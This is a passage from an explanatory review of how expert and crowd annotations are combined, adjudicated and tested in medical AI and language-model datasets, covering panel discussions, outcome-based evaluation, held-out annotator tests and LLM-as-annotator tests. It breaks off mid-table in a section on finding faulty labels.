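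*Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* gives some reason for caution. Three experts diagnosed 11 patients who might have a neurodegenerative disease, and a facilitator made sure everyone could speak during the discussion. Discussion raised agreement from 52% to 94%, but the experts' average confidence in their diagnoses, 85% beforehand, did not rise. Some experts may have given way without being convinced, or the discussion may have supplied better reasons while also revealing how hard the cases were.

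A single final label also doesn't show how difficult a case was. Raghu and colleagues show two retinal photographs that a panel graded as free of retinopathy. Before the discussion, every doctor had given the first photograph that grade, but the grades for the second varied widely. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that giving such cases one definite label biases tests against models that express uncertainty. A project can preserve this information by keeping the independent labels alongside the adjudicated one.

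### Errors that never reach the discussion

Panels usually discuss only the cases on which they disagree. If all three specialists on a panel overlook a lesion, the image enters the test set as healthy without further review. At the miss rates Krause and colleagues measured, three specialists who erred independently would all miss about 1% of moderate or worse cases. The figure would be higher if the specialists tended to find the same cases hard.

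Adding an AI model as an annotator can bring some of these cases to the panel. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. After people had annotated the answers, the researchers had GPT-5 look for errors too, and sent its disagreements with the annotators to adjudicators. Of the 834 passages adjudicated, 389 were included only because GPT-5 had flagged them.

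Only 2% of the AI model's flags counted as correct when the researchers scored them against passages on which all the human annotators agreed, but 90% did after medical experts adjudicated the disputed passages. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the model had helped choose the passages the experts reviewed. But the annotators had still overlooked many errors, and a developer who trusted their agreement would have rejected a useful detector.

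The adjudicators in this study ruled separately, without discussion, and some passages went to two of them. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of these passages, but alpha was only 0.05 because they judged most passages to contain an error. The adjudicators also read the earlier comments before deciding, and Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could sway them. One adjudicator's ruling is therefore a weak standard for cases like these.

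Discussion also can't reveal a disease that the image doesn't show. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that detect infection around the roots of teeth, examined 44 studies. In 34 of them, the diagnoses used as correct answers came from people reading the same X-ray as the model, or their source was unclear. To identify infections that don't show on the X-ray, researchers need other evidence, such as what later happened to the patient.

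### A senior pathologist's ruling

Some projects replace the panel discussion with one senior expert. *CytoCrowd* (Si, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 446 microscope images of cells. Four pathologists, each with more than ten years' experience, independently drew boxes around objects of interest and assigned each object to one of 34 categories, producing 14,579 labels. A senior pathologist then reviewed every label and settled on a final set of 6,402 objects.

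The four pathologists often disagreed about whether there was anything to label. Only 11% of the cells were marked by all four, while 35% were marked by just one. The dataset includes the original labels and the senior pathologist's ruling, so researchers can test how well a method recovers the ruling from the four opinions.

| Method | Category matches the senior pathologist's |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.3% |
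| Dawid and Skene's algorithm | 89.3% |
| DeepEdit, a specialised image model | 89.9% |
| Two general-purpose vision-language models | 44.1% and 43.7% |

Si and colleagues suggest that majority vote did better because all four annotators were reliable experts, which left few errors for a more complex method to correct. This fits the theory that Dawid and Skene's algorithm helps most when annotators differ in skill. But the senior pathologist saw the four labels before ruling and may have tended to side with the majority, which would favour majority vote.

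The scores also leave out the biggest source of disagreement, because they count only objects that a method located correctly. Missing a cell, or marking one that the senior pathologist rejected, doesn't lower a method's score. The benchmark trains its image models on the senior pathologist's labels, not the four original sets, so it can't show whether training on several annotators' labels works better than training on one annotator's. Si and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single expert may introduce bias, and suggest adding labels confirmed by biopsy.

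### Training on adjudicated labels

Two recent studies of spinal inflammation come closer to comparing adjudicated with independent labels for training. In *Automated detection of spinal bone marrow oedema in axial spondyloarthritis*, Jamaludin, Windsor and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect bone marrow swelling on MRI scans. Two experts had scored the scans independently in up to three sessions. The first model learned from the scores that stayed the same between sessions. The second learned from outlines of the swelling that another expert drew by hand, using the existing scores as a guide.

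The model trained on independent scores had an AUC of 0.94, against 0.88 for the one trained on the adjudicator's outlines. The test used labels that both original experts had agreed on, which favoured the first model. However, the first model also did better, at 0.97 to 0.91, on patients from another clinical trial where different experts had scored the scans, so its advantage can't be entirely due to copying the first two experts' habits.

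This still isn't evidence that adjudication makes training labels worse. The adjudicator outlined only 1,208 sections of spine, while the independent scores covered about 12,000. Also, one model gave a yes-or-no answer for each section, while the other drew the swelling.

In *Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints*, Jamaludin, Windsor and colleagues (2026) adapted the method by Tanno and colleagues to train one model on every expert's labels from every session. The model classifies damage to the joints between the spine and the pelvis. On two clinical trials held out of training, its AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.99, depending on the type of damage.

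The researchers report that models did worse when trained and tested on individual experts' scores than on consensus labels. As in the study of amyloid plaques, the training and test labels changed together, so the difference may come from the consensus test being easier. The researchers also made the consensus labels without discussion, by dropping any part of a joint on which the experts disagreed. In one trial, this removed about half of the roughly 12,000 areas scored for fatty damage. The models' high scores therefore describe cases on which the experts already agreed, while a panel discussion would have concentrated on the excluded cases.

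## Tests against what happened to the patients

Researchers can test a model against a recorded outcome, such as a patient's death, instead of a panel's diagnosis, which is still an opinion. They then don't have to decide whose labels to trust, and a mistake that every annotator shares can lower the model's score instead of going unnoticed. However, annotators usually label something other than the outcome, such as how ill a patient looks now or how abnormal some cells are, so a model can learn correct labels and still predict the outcome badly.

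### Eleven consultants and sixty patient records

Sylolypavan and colleagues used grades that eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital had each given to the same 60 patient records. The grades ran from A, for a stable patient on little support, to E, for a patient with dangerously abnormal readings who was probably on a lot of support. Each record held six numbers: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen level in the blood, the blood pressure and the heart rate.

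The researchers trained one random forest per consultant. A random forest is a model that combines the answers of many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the record. They tested the models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. An A counted as correct for a discharged patient and an E for a patient who died, while B, C and D always counted as wrong.

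The eleven models often graded the same patient differently. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.255, and for individual pairs it ranged from −0.01 to 0.48.

The researchers also measured how well a model could reproduce each consultant's grades, which they call learnability. They trained a model on four-fifths of a consultant's records, compared its predictions with the consultant's grades on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for all 60. Learnability ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. They then trained one model on the majority vote of all eleven consultants, and another on the vote of only those whose learnability reached 0.7 (consultants 2, 4 and 8).

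All these scores are a form of F1 that pools the results for every grade:

F1 = 2 × right / (2 × right + false positives + false negatives)

A wrong answer here is both a false positive for the grade the model gave and a false negative for the correct grade, so the formula reduces to the share of records the model graded correctly.

| Training labels | F1 on the Swiss records |
|---|---|
| One consultant, average of eleven models | 0.303 |
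| One consultant, worst and best models | 0.148 and 0.501 |
| Majority vote of all eleven | 0.254 |
| Majority vote of the most learnable | 0.438 |
| None (always answer A) | 0.500 |

Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that an ordinary majority vote produces poor models, and that developers should remove annotators with low learnability before merging labels.

### Why the filtered vote scored higher

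Neither vote scored as well as giving every patient an A. Consultant 2's model was the only one to beat that score, and only slightly. It gave an A to 71% of the records, including those of about 780 of the 1,300 patients who were within an hour of death. The researchers acknowledge that most of their models performed poorly and suggest the small training set as one possible reason.

The scoring favours models that answer A often. The models of consultants 2, 4 and 8 recognised the most discharged patients, which may follow from how the filter works, because a consultant who gives many patients the same grade is easier to predict. Consultant 2 graded 55% of the training records A, so always answering A would have matched 55% of those grades, while the trained model matched 72%. A consultant who graded everyone A would have a perfect learnability of 1, and their model would score higher than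 both votes. Learnability measures consistency, so it can't distinguish a reliable expert from one who is consistently wrong.

A vote can also remove extreme grades. If five consultants grade a patient A and six choose B, the training label is B, and a model that learns to answer B for such patients is not counted as correct when they are discharged. To help check this, the researchers trained single decision trees and tested them on 1,064 Swiss patients, using either the last hour's record or a weighted average of the predicted grades over five hours, with A as 1 and E as 5. In the strict version of the average, only a score of exactly 1 counted as discharge and only a score above 4 as death. In the lenient version, a score of 3 or less counted as discharge and 4 or more as death.

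| Training labels | Right, last hour | Right, five hours, strict | Right, five hours, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant, average of eleven models | 254 | 217 | 497 |
| Majority vote of all eleven | 202 | 187 | 473 |
| Majority vote of the most learnable | 414 | 374 | 480 |

The filtered vote's large lead almost disappears when middle grades can count. Under the last-hour scoring, its lead came entirely from discharged patients, where it got 287 right and the full vote got 71. The full vote did slightly better on deaths, with 131 right against 127. So the full vote seems to have suppressed grade A but not grade E. The filtered vote's counts were identical to those of consultant 2's tree, so adding two more consultants gained nothing in that test.

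In the lenient version, both votes did slightly worse than the average single-consultant model. This is weak evidence against merging, because trees trained on 60 records can change a lot if a few records change. Consultants 2, 4 and 8 gave an E to only six, three and one of the records respectively, so their models had very few examples of patients close to death.

Sixty records are also too few to decide which consultants to exclude. Consultant 4 passed the filter with a model that matched 42 of the 60 grades, while consultant 10 failed with a model that matched 39. Chance alone typically changes such a count by three or four.

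### The search for a "super expert"

Sylolypavan and colleagues wanted to know whether intensive care has a "super expert", a senior doctor whose rulings could settle disagreements. The data were anonymous, so they didn't know who was senior. They reasoned instead that if some consultants were better than others, those with high learnability should also produce the best models for the Swiss patients. The correlation between the two scores was 0.51, which they considered weak, and they concluded that a super expert may not always exist.

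Learnability is a poor substitute for seniority, because an experienced consultant who weighs several readings together may be harder to imitate from 60 records than a junior colleague who follows one simple rule. With only eleven consultants, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.13 to 0.85. In the five-hour test, the correlation was 0.64 under strict scoring and −0.51 under lenient scoring. Consultant 11, who had the lowest learnability in the first experiment, produced the best tree under lenient scoring, and consultant 8, who had the highest, produced the worst.

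The hospital had also anonymised the 60 training patients, so the researchers could not find out what happened to them. They could therefore test the models against patient outcomes, but not the consultants' own grades. For safety-critical systems, the researchers suggest also checking each model on cases that an expert panel has already solved. That could catch an annotator who is consistently wrong, although it would again make expert opinion the standard.

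### Breast and prostate cancer

Pathologists grade breast tumours by scoring three features from 1 to 3: the number of dividing cells, how abnormal the cell nuclei look, and how much of the tumour still forms tubes. The total helps doctors judge how the disease will develop. For *Deep learning models for histologic grading of breast cancer* (2022), Jaroensri, Wulczyn and colleagues had three pathologists from a group of ten score each slide, and trained models on the majority vote. They then compared the models' scores with how the disease progressed in 829 patients from a separate collection, 93 of whom got worse during follow-up.

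They used the c-index, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the patient with the higher score got worse first. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Source of the total score | C-index | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.58 | 0.52–0.64 |
| Pathologist | 0.58 | 0.51–0.63 |
| Majority vote of three pathologists | 0.61 | 0.54–0.66 |

The vote did best, but the intervals overlap too much to show a real advantage. The researchers also compared sets of labels and did not train a model on one pathologist's scores, so the study can't show whether three pathologists produced a better model than one would have.

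The model would have looked better if it had been judged by its agreement with pathologists. On all three features, it agreed with individual pathologists slightly better than they agreed with one another, but it predicted the disease no better than a pathologist did. A model can therefore agree better with annotators without getting better at predicting what happens to patients.

The model did have an advantage on another measure that doesn't depend on annotators, the activity of the gene Ki-67, which indicates how fast cells are dividing. The model's score for dividing cells had a correlation of 0.47 with Ki-67 activity, compared with 0.37 for the pathologists' score. This analysis was exploratory, but the model may have averaged out some of the pathologists' random errors, as the digit classifier did with corrupted labels.

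All the c-indices were low, and grading errors may not be the main reason. Half the patients had about two years of follow-up or less, and some breast cancers return much later. Jaroensri and colleagues also lacked treatment records for most patients. If doctors treat high-grade tumours more aggressively and the treatment works, those patients do better than their grade predicted, so a correct grade looks wrong.

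Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021) had longer follow-up in *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*. They trained a model on pathologists' annotations and tested it on 1,517 Austrian patients, 53 of whom died of the disease. The model's c-index was 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the grades in the original pathology reports. The difference was the same size among the 1,327 patients with no known treatment after surgery, which is a partial check on the effect of treatment.

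However, some of the model's lead may come from fitting its risk score to deaths in this group of patients, regardless of how well it graded the tissue. The model measured how much of each tumour showed each growth pattern, and the researchers used the deaths to convert those amounts into a score. The pathologists' grades were not adjusted in this way. The researchers left out each patient in turn when calculating that patient's risk, which kept the patient's own outcome out of the calculation, but the score was still fitted to the rest of the group.

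### An error that averaging did not remove

Biopsies can reveal errors that several radiologists share. *Re-thinking and Re-labeling LIDC-IDRI for Robust Pulmonary Cancer Prediction* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) examined the most widely used public collection of lung nodules, small growths visible on CT scans. Radiologists had rated each nodule's likelihood of cancer from 1 to 5, without clinical information and assuming that every patient was a 60-year-old male smoker. The researchers averaged the ratings for nodules that at least three radiologists had identified and trained a model on the averages.

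Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 180 nodules from a Shanghai hospital, half of which biopsies had shown to be malignant. The model recognised 88 of the 90 cancers but only 21 of the 90 harmless nodules. When tested against the radiologists' ratings, the same kind of model had performed about as well as the experts, so a test against those ratings would not have exposed the problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the radiologists leaned towards calling nodules malignant, which would be a shared error.

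The test probably exaggerates the bias, because it included only biopsied nodules. Doctors usually biopsy a nodule because it looks suspicious, so the harmless ones in this test were probably harder to recognise than most. The scans also came from a different hospital. The researchers then relabelled the public collection by comparing its nodules with the biopsied ones. A model trained on the new labels recognised 61 cancers and 60 harmless nodules. Accuracy rose from 61% to 67%, but the model missed many more cancers.

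### When an outcome is a fair test of a label

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, analyse what goes wrong when a recorded result stands in for what experts are judging. Sometimes the result measures something else. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, describe the use of healthcare costs to decide which patients need extra care. In the United States, Black patients often incur lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so a doctor who correctly ranked patients by need would look inaccurate if researchers scored the ranking against costs.

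The intensive-care test has a milder version of this problem. A severe grade describes a patient's present state, and many patients arrive extremely ill and recover. Sylolypavan and colleagues reduced this mismatch between grade and outcome by testing only on the final hours before death or discharge. But doctors decide when to discharge patients, so the discharge half of the test still depends on human judgement.

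*Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* (Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that timing matters. Five clinicians read 300 intensive-care notes and judged whether the writer thought the patient was improving or deteriorating. The researchers compared these judgments with labels inferred automatically from the patient's stay, using only notes on which at least four clinicians agreed on improvement or deterioration.

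| When the note was written | Automatic label | Clinicians agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Within three days before death | Deteriorating | 9 of 10 |
| Within three days before discharge home | Improving | 33 of 33 |
| Within three days after admission | Deteriorating | 5 of 12 |

Some patients improved soon after admission, so the automatic label was often wrong for them. The numbers are small and exclude the notes the clinicians disagreed on, where an independent answer would be most useful.

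Missing outcomes are a different problem, because researchers learn a biopsy result only if a doctor orders the biopsy. If experts consistently dismiss a certain kind of nodule, no biopsy will show that they were wrong, however many patients the researchers follow.

An imperfect outcome can still be useful for comparing a consensus model with a single-expert model if its flaws affect both equally. Short follow-up, for example, would probably lower both scores. But the strict scoring in the intensive-care test affected the models unequally, because it favoured whichever model gave the most A grades.

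If outcomes are good enough for testing, developers can also train on them without annotators. Walhagen, Bengtsson and colleagues (2022) did this in *AI-based prostate analysis system trained without human supervision to predict patient outcome* because subjective grades limit the accuracy of models trained on them. Once a model has been trained on outcomes, an outside check requires new patients or another kind of evidence.

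De-Arteaga and colleagues train a model on experts' decisions for the kinds of cases that experts judge consistently, and on recorded outcomes for the rest. They tested it on calls to a child-abuse hotline, where the recorded outcome was whether the authorities later removed the child from home. This outcome misses children who are at risk but don't need to be removed. The combined model was better at identifying cases that the call workers considered high-risk but that the outcome didn't capture. The method assumes that experts are right when they are consistent. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may instead share a false belief, and that the recorded data alone cannot rule this out.

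## Tests on annotators the model never learned from

Many tasks have no recorded outcome to test against. No objective test can show which of two chatbot answers is better, and a patient's outcome may not be known for years. A developer with several annotators can still test a model by leaving one annotator's labels out of training and measuring how well the model agrees with that person.

### How the test works

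Suppose several radiologists have labelled scans at one hospital. The test has four steps:

1. Train the model on the labels of every radiologist except one.
2. On scans the model hasn't seen, measure how often it agrees with the held-out radiologist.
3. Measure how often the other radiologists agree with that person on the same scans.
4. Repeat with each radiologist held out in turn.

The third step provides a standard for judging the result, because 80% agreement with a new person would be poor on an easy task and excellent on a hard one.

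A developer who trained on a single expert can run the same test by treating the other experts as held out. For example, suppose three radiologists, A, B and C, label scans as suspicious or clear. One scan in five shows a faint spot. A's rule is to label these scans suspicious, while B and C's rule is to label them clear. All three follow the same rule on the other scans, and each breaks their own rule by mistake on a random 5% of scans. A model trained on one radiologist learns that person's rule but not the random mistakes.

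| | Agrees with A | Agrees with B | Agrees with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on A | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| Model trained on B | 77% | 95% | 95% |
| Model trained on C | 77% | 95% | 95% |
| Radiologist A | – | 74% | 74% |
| Radiologist B | 74% | – | 91% |
| Radiologist C | 74% | 91% | – |

Every model agrees with its own radiologist 95% of the time, so telling the models apart requires labels from radiologists they weren't trained on. The model trained on A agrees with B on only 77% of scans, while C agrees with B on 91%, because the model has learned A's tendency to call faint spots suspicious. With 200 test scans, the 77% would typically vary by about 3 percentage points by chance, so the 14-point gap would be easy to see.

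The hospital needs both B and C to find the problem. With only A and B, it would see the model agree with B on 77% of scans and A agree with B on 74%, so the model would seem to do better than a radiologist. Even with all three, the test shows only that A's rule is unusual. It can't show whose rule is right, just as the comparison with four colleagues in the mouse study couldn't show whether expert 1 was wrong.

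The model trained on B agrees with C on 95% of scans, more than B does, because it doesn't make B's random slips. Matching human agreement is therefore a modest achievement, though some researchers treat it as the most a model can achieve. *Objective Assessment of Ideomotor Limb Apraxia Using Markerless Computer Vision*, a plan for testing a model that scores patients' movements, calls it the realistic ceiling. A model could agree with C on 91% of scans and still be wrong by C's rule on one scan in twenty. If those scans all showed the same kind of tumour, that would be worse than B's random slips.

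When researchers use a panel's majority vote as the standard, they also need to leave each person out of the vote that judges that person. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, seven reviewers looked for prolonged seizures in brain recordings, and their majority vote identified eight cases. Reviewer 1 had a sensitivity of 75% against the full panel but only 60% against the other six. Leaving reviewer 1 out of the vote also raised the AI model's sensitivity from 87.5% to 100%. However, leaving out one reviewer reduced the number of cases, in one instance to three, so a single recording could change the result by a third.

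### Thirteen experts and 200 heart images

When annotators give measurements instead of categories, researchers can compare the model's errors with the spread of the experts' answers. In *Automated Left Ventricular Dimension Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence*, Howard, Stowell and colleagues (2021) trained a model to measure the heart's main pumping chamber on ultrasound images from UK hospitals. Nine experts divided the 2,056 development images, with one expert labeling each. For the test, these nine and four new experts each measured 200 other images twice, without seeing one another's answers.

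The researchers took the median of the thirteen experts' measurements as the correct answer for each image. The table gives the standard deviation of the errors.

| Measurement | Model | Individual experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber width, heart relaxed | 2.5 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Chamber width, heart contracted | 4.3 mm | 5.3 mm |
| Thickness of the wall between the chambers | 1.8 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Thickness of the rear wall | 1.4 mm | 2.2 mm |

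The model came closer to the median than the individual experts did, even though the median included the experts' own measurements. Theory predicts this result when several people split the training images among themselves.

The spread of the experts' measurements also helps explain the model's errors. Howard and colleagues point out that when a model disagrees with a single expert, the cause may be a fault in the model, a bias in the expert or an unclear image. With 26 measurements per image, they could see that the model made its largest errors on poor images, where the experts' measurements varied too. For chamber width, the standard deviation of the model's error was 3.5 mm across all 200 images, compared with 4.5 mm on an earlier set labelled by one expert per image. The earlier figure was probably higher partly because each expert's own errors counted against the model.

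This was only partly a test on new annotators. Nine of the thirteen experts had labelled the development images, and the median combined their answers with those of the four newcomers, so the result doesn't show how well the model would match the newcomers alone. The model and the experts both had trouble telling the rear wall from part of the nearby mitral valve, so they may share errors that this test can't detect.

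### New annotators and new patients

Testing a model on a held-out annotator can reveal a personal bias that the model has copied, but not an error that all the annotators share. Estimates of accuracy based on agreement alone can't reveal shared errors either.

The test also can't show how the model would perform at other hospitals if the held-out annotator labels scans from the same hospital as everyone else. That requires external validation, which uses scans of other hospitals' patients, often made with different equipment. External validation usually brings in new annotators too, so when a model's score falls, it can be hard to tell whether the new scans or the new labels caused the drop.

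In *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy*, Avram, Shwartz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an advanced form of tissue loss in three-dimensional scans of the retina. They used 3,883 scans labelled by three graders at a hospital in Jerusalem. The model's AUC was 0.97 on Jerusalem patients kept out of training but only 0.88 on 964 scans from clinics in Houston, graded by a different group.

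The researchers then asked the Jerusalem graders to label 200 of the Houston scans. The two groups agreed with a kappa of 0.65. The model's kappa was 0.57 with one group and 0.56 with the other. These similar scores suggest that the model had not copied the Jerusalem graders' habits, which should have made it agree with them more than with the other group.

Avram and colleagues name inconsistency between graders as one likely reason for the lower AUC in Houston. Random inconsistency could contribute, but a difference in the two groups' habits is probably not the main cause, because the Jerusalem graders disagreed with the model about as often as the Houston graders did on the same scans. With only 200 scans, though, the 90% confidence intervals for the model's kappas run from 0.42 to about 0.7, so the model could still be moderately biased towards one group. The patients and scanning settings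 also differed. Among patients whose disease involved abnormal blood vessels, the AUC fell even further, from 0.93 to 0.79. All the scans came from one make of scanner, so this external validation doesn't test how the model would handle another.

A model can also disagree with new annotators because it makes fewer mistakes than they do. In *Diagnosis of nasal bone fractures on plain radiographs via convolutional neural networks*, two radiologists read X-rays from outside the model's development data. Their kappa was 0.67 with each other but 0.28 to 0.41 with the model, so the model would have failed a test based on agreement. Yet against the study's reference diagnoses, the model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.799 and 0.749 for the radiologists. The confidence intervals overlap, so the model may not be better. But if the radiologists tended to miss the same fractures, a model that found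 those fractures would agree with them less.

### Questions written by new people

In language research, annotators often write the examples as well as the answers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets made this way. Two contain multiple-choice questions, one about science (OpenBookQA) and the other about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). In the third, MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained a language model without any examples by a group of five annotators, then tested it on that group's examples. They repeated this with five different groups and compared each result with the result on a random test set of the same size.

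| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Change in accuracy with new writers, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Accuracy fell for every group in OpenBookQA but for only about half the groups in the other two datasets. The CommonsenseQA figures are very uncertain because each group had written only about 40 to 100 questions and the results varied by 7 to 11 points between runs.

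A fall in accuracy might only mean that the new writers' questions were harder. To check, Geva and colleagues held out each dataset's five most productive writers one at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. If the questions were just harder, training on a few of them should barely have improved accuracy on the rest. In the two question datasets, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers, so the earlier training data had lacked something particular to each writer. In MNLI, accuracy barely changed, which suggests that difficulty explained most of the differences there.

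For some of these writers, accuracy had not fallen at first, probably because their questions were easy. A simple comparison between old and new annotators can therefore hide a bias as well as exaggerate one.

The model could pick up these personal differences because writers leave traces in their text. When the researchers trained a model to recognise the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers from their questions, it reached F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91. An annotator who only labels existing X-rays leaves no such traces in the images, so the large falls in OpenBookQA are a poor guide to radiology. Geva and colleagues recommend that developers use different annotators for the training and test sets.

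### Predicting which answer a new person prefers

Chatbot developers often train a reward model, which scores each answer by predicting how much people will like it. The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model has learned the tastes of a few annotators, the chatbot will learn to please them in particular.

OpenAI tested for this when it developed InstructGPT, an early model trained on people's preferences. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The reward model learned to score answers from every pair in a ranking. The difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one, so a difference of 1 means a 73% chance.

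The researchers divided the contractors into five groups and, for each group, trained a reward model on the other four and tested it on that group. The reward models predicted the held-out group's preferences correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A reward model therefore predicted a new contractor's choice almost as well as another contractor's choice would have, and little of its accuracy came from learning individual tastes.

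OpenAI also hired a separate set of people who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. Like the original contractors, they strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, but the 69.6% can't be judged against that figure because it came from a different set of people.

Both sets of people came from the same two recruitment companies. If contractors from these companies all liked long, confident answers more than the public does, the reward model could learn that preference and still pass both tests. It might also work poorly for users with less typical tastes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 newer reward models on prompts with four answers in different styles, where the best answer depended on the user's preferences. The best model picked the right answer only 49.27% of the time.

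Newer systems try to adapt to each user, which changes what a test on new people measures. *LoRe* (2025) reports accuracy separately for users whose preferences were in the training data and for "unseen" users, but the model first adjusts to a few labelled examples from each unseen user. This score shows how quickly the model adapts to a new person, and it could be high even if the model would predict that person's preferences poorly without those examples.

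### Can an AI model replace an annotator?

The same comparison can help a project decide whether to replace some of its human annotators with a large language model. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned it into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three human annotators, and 50 to 100 items that all of them have labelled are usually enough.

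The researchers hold out one annotator at a time. For each item, they check whether the model or the held-out annotator agrees with more of the remaining annotators. The better one gets a point, and both get one if they tie. The model beats that annotator if its share of points is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin. It passes the test if it beats at least half the annotators.

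The margin reflects how much money and effort the AI model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for untrained online workers. Suppose that on 100 items the AI model does better on 12, the person does better on 18, and they tie on 70. Each gets a point for a tie, so the AI model has 82 points and the person has 88. If the person is an expert, the AI model has to beat 68 points, and its lead of 14 is more than twice the standard error of 5.5, so it wins. If the person is an untrained online worker, the AI model has to beat 78, and its lead of 4 could easily be due to chance.

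The same labels can therefore justify replacing an expert but not an online worker, and the AI model wins against the expert despite doing slightly worse. This makes sense if experts' time is the main expense. In medicine, a developer might want a smaller margin because mistakes can matter more than the cost of labels. Calderon and colleagues accept that the consequences of mistakes should affect the choice.

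They tried the test on ten datasets with six AI models from 2024 or earlier. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one version of the prompt, but the results depended on what the annotators were judging. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for features involving colour, such as the number of colours, but did poorly on shape, such as whether the border was irregular.

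A poor annotator can do well on this test by repeating the most common answer, because the test counts agreement without correcting for chance. In one case, people had rated summaries of articles from 1 to 5 for factual consistency, and 89% of their ratings were 5. Mistral was the only AI model that passed on this measure, and the only one that also gave mostly 5s. Across all four qualities that people rated, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs. The researchers propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

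The test has a more basic limit. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are categories, an AI model gets the highest possible score by always giving the annotators' majority answer, even when it is wrong, so a model that corrected the majority's mistakes would lose points. Comparing a model with careless annotators could also make it look good, so the researchers ask users of the test to report how well the annotators agreed with one another.

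### A test for annotators who label different items

The original test requires the same people to label every item, which large projects rarely arrange. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a version in November 2026 that needs only three or more labels per item, from any annotators. It works by measuring how much a panel's agreement changes when an AI model takes one of the seats:

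1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the three labels.
3. Replace one human label on each item with the AI model's label and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat many times to see how much the change in alpha varies by chance.

The model passes if the researchers can be confident that it increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must stay above 0.56.

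Omar and colleagues tested 18 AI models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. This rose to 95 when each model used the prompting method that worked best for it. About 100 items were often enough for the test. All the text models passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on judging how persuasive a text was.

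One of the datasets, a set of everyday photographs, also has reliable correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. The average person labelled 94% of these photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of AI model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where people are mostly right, but people made few mistakes on these photographs that a model could share. Omar and colleagues state that the test can't detect errors that an AI model shares with the human annotators.

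The test also becomes less meaningful when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1, because replacing one near-random label with another changes little. The researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

An AI model that fits the whole panel may still fit some annotators badly. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the test when the researchers drew labels from all annotators. When they repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

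In both studies, the large language models may have already learned from the annotators, because companies train these models on public text that may include published datasets and their labels. Calderon and colleagues mention this risk and note that one of their datasets is available only on request. A project can avoid the problem by labeling its own new items for the test.

Medical researchers ask a similar question about AI readers. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* compared three doctors with software that estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray, using an equivalence index to judge whether the software and the doctors were interchangeable.

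### Using a model to find faulty labels

Developers can also use a model's predictions to check the annotators. Hsu, Luo and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Improving Medical Annotation Quality to Decrease Labeling Burden Using Stratified Noisy Cross-Validation* on 70,000 retinal photographs that 43 graders had examined for signs of glaucoma. Each photograph had only one grader's label, so they couldn't look for disagreements between graders.

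The researchers split the photographs at random into two halves and trained a model on each. Each model then predicted the labels in the other half, so it couldn't have memorised them. They gave every label a quality score based on the model's confidence. The score was positive if the model's prediction matched the label on whether the patient should see a specialist, and negative if it didn't. A label of "no glaucoma" on a photograph that the model rated "high risk" with 95% confidence would score −0.95.

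An independent glaucoma specialist then graded the 1,277 photographs with the lowest scores, without seeing the original labels or knowing why the researchers had chosen these images.

| Original label | Specialist: refer | Specialist: don't refer |
|---|---|---|
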